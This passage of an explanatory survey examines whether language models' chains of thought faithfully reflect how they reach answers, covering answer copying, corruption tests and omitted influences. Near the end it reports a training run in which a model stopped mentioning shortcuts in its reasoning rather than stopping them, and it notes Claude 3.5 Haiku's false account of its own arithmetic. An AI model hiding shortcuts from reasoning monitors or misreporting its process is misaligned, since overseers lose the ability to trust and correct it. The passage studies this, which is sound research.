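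| Model | Counting letters | KnowLogic (logic) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.8% → 99.2% | 29.4% → 54.0% | 3.3% → 76.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% → 92.6% | 29.7% → 51.6% | 0% → 73.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 17.3% → 73.3% | 24.9% → 27.2% | 0% → 63.3% |

On AIME, almost every right answer depended on the reasoning. On one problem, R1 first guessed about 20, then worked out the correct answer, 211.

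The guess still affected how long the models wrote, with chains of thought 21% to 43% longer when the guess was further from the reasoned answer. To test whether the question was prompting this extra reflection, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the 14B model had worked out its first answer. The model then wrote 31% to 53% less after that point, while accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. So even when a model needs its early steps to reach the answer, much of what it writes afterwards may add nothing.

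### Copying the last number

Some small models take their final answer from the last number in the text, even when the steps before it lead to a different answer. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) tested three models of one to three billion parameters on GSM8K. When the models wrote freely, their final answer matched the last number in the chain of thought 96% to 97% of the time.

That figure alone proves little, because a worked solution normally ends with its result. Liu therefore took problems the models had solved, edited the solutions, and then asked the models for the answer. This table shows how often they answered correctly.

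| What the model sees | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chain of thought | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Correct steps, then a wrong final number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |

Qwen could finish 39.9% of the problems from the correct steps, but when there was a wrong number to copy, it copied that number 92% of the time and got only 7.6% of the problems right. In a related test, Qwen copied a wrong number 89% of the time when the number followed "the answer is", but 21% of the time when the number appeared in a note.

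In the coat problem, such a model might read that 150 less 20% is 120, that the second discount takes off another 12, and that "the answer is 105". It would then answer 105, although it might have subtracted 12 from 120 correctly if the text had stopped before giving an answer.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that corruption tests can exaggerate the importance of the last reasoning steps when a solution ends by stating its answer, as the standard GSM8K solutions do. Corrupting the last third of these solutions lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. When Garcia removed the answer line and corrupted the last third again, accuracy fell by only four points.

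Another experiment varied the steps and the answer line separately.

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen2.5-3B correct | Qwen3-8B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The answer line had much more influence than the steps, though correct steps still kept the models from repeating some wrong answer lines. The models may still be able to reason, since repeating an answer that a text already states is a natural way to complete it, especially if the model responds as if asked what the solution concluded.

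The effect also depends on the model and the test. A wrong answer line misled Qwen3-14B 48% of the time, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) 30% and Qwen2.5-32B only 1%. The two studies seem to disagree about Qwen2.5-7B. Liu found that it copied a wrong number 9.5% of the time, while Garcia found that it followed a wrong answer line 59% of the time in one format and 100% in another. Much of the difference may be because Liu left the right answer in the text just before the wrong number, whereas Garcia replaced the line that gave the answer.

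Small models need the steps when they write a solution themselves. Garcia had Qwen2.5-3B write its own chains of thought and forced an answer after each step. The model was right 1.5% of the time with no steps, 2% after one, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% after the full chain. It needed the early steps to reach the number it later copied, even though a corruption test on the finished solutions could have suggested that those steps were useless.

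This problem mainly affects tests that edit a finished solution and leave the answer in place. Lanham and colleagues largely avoided it by having the model write the rest of the reasoning again after they inserted a mistake, so it couldn't copy the answer from an old answer line.

### Reasons that the text leaves out

A chain of thought can cause the answer and still omit what shaped the reasoning. Tests show this with hints that experimenters plant in the prompt. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found a similar problem with ordinary prompts. Dang and colleagues describe the finding as a form of rationalisation, in which a systematic bias shapes the model's answer and the written reasoning then justifies it.

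Reversing a question can show that a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. Suppose a model tends to answer yes to comparisons. Asked whether one river is longer than another, it answers yes and gives two lengths that support this. Asked the same question with the rivers reversed, it answers yes again and gives different lengths. Either text would look reasonable on its own, and neither mentions the tendency to say yes. A single contradiction could be chance, so the test needs many pairs of questions, with the model answering yes to both questions each time.

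Training can make omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which the company accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the 61% drop overstates any real improvement.

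A penalty on the text can have this effect because a model can avoid the penalty just as well by not writing about the shortcut as by not taking it. The penalty would have looked like a large success to someone who monitored only the reasoning. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Working space or record

Some researchers conclude from such results that a chain of thought isn't a record of the model's computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added numbers supports this view, as do the omitted hints and the pages that R1 wrote after its answer was already readable. Others point out that models can't solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. R1's rise from 3.3% to 76.7% on AIME is difficult to explain if the text doesn't contribute to the answer.

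A model may need its written reasoning as working space even if the text is an incomplete record of how it reached the answer. A student's rough notes may contain every intermediate number but omit the reasons the student tried that method or guessed at the end. If a model runs a fixed number of sequential steps in each forward pass, a calculation that needs more steps has to pass some of its results through written tokens. The text is therefore most likely to contain real intermediate results when the model can't solve the problem directly. Even then, some lines may not have affected the answer.

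Following a cue, on the other hand, takes very few steps. However hard the question is, a model can copy the answer letter a professor suggests in a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write down that it did so. Several pages of correct algebra are good evidence that the model worked on the problem. But if the last line gives an answer that doesn't follow from the algebra, the model may have taken that answer from a source the algebra doesn't show.
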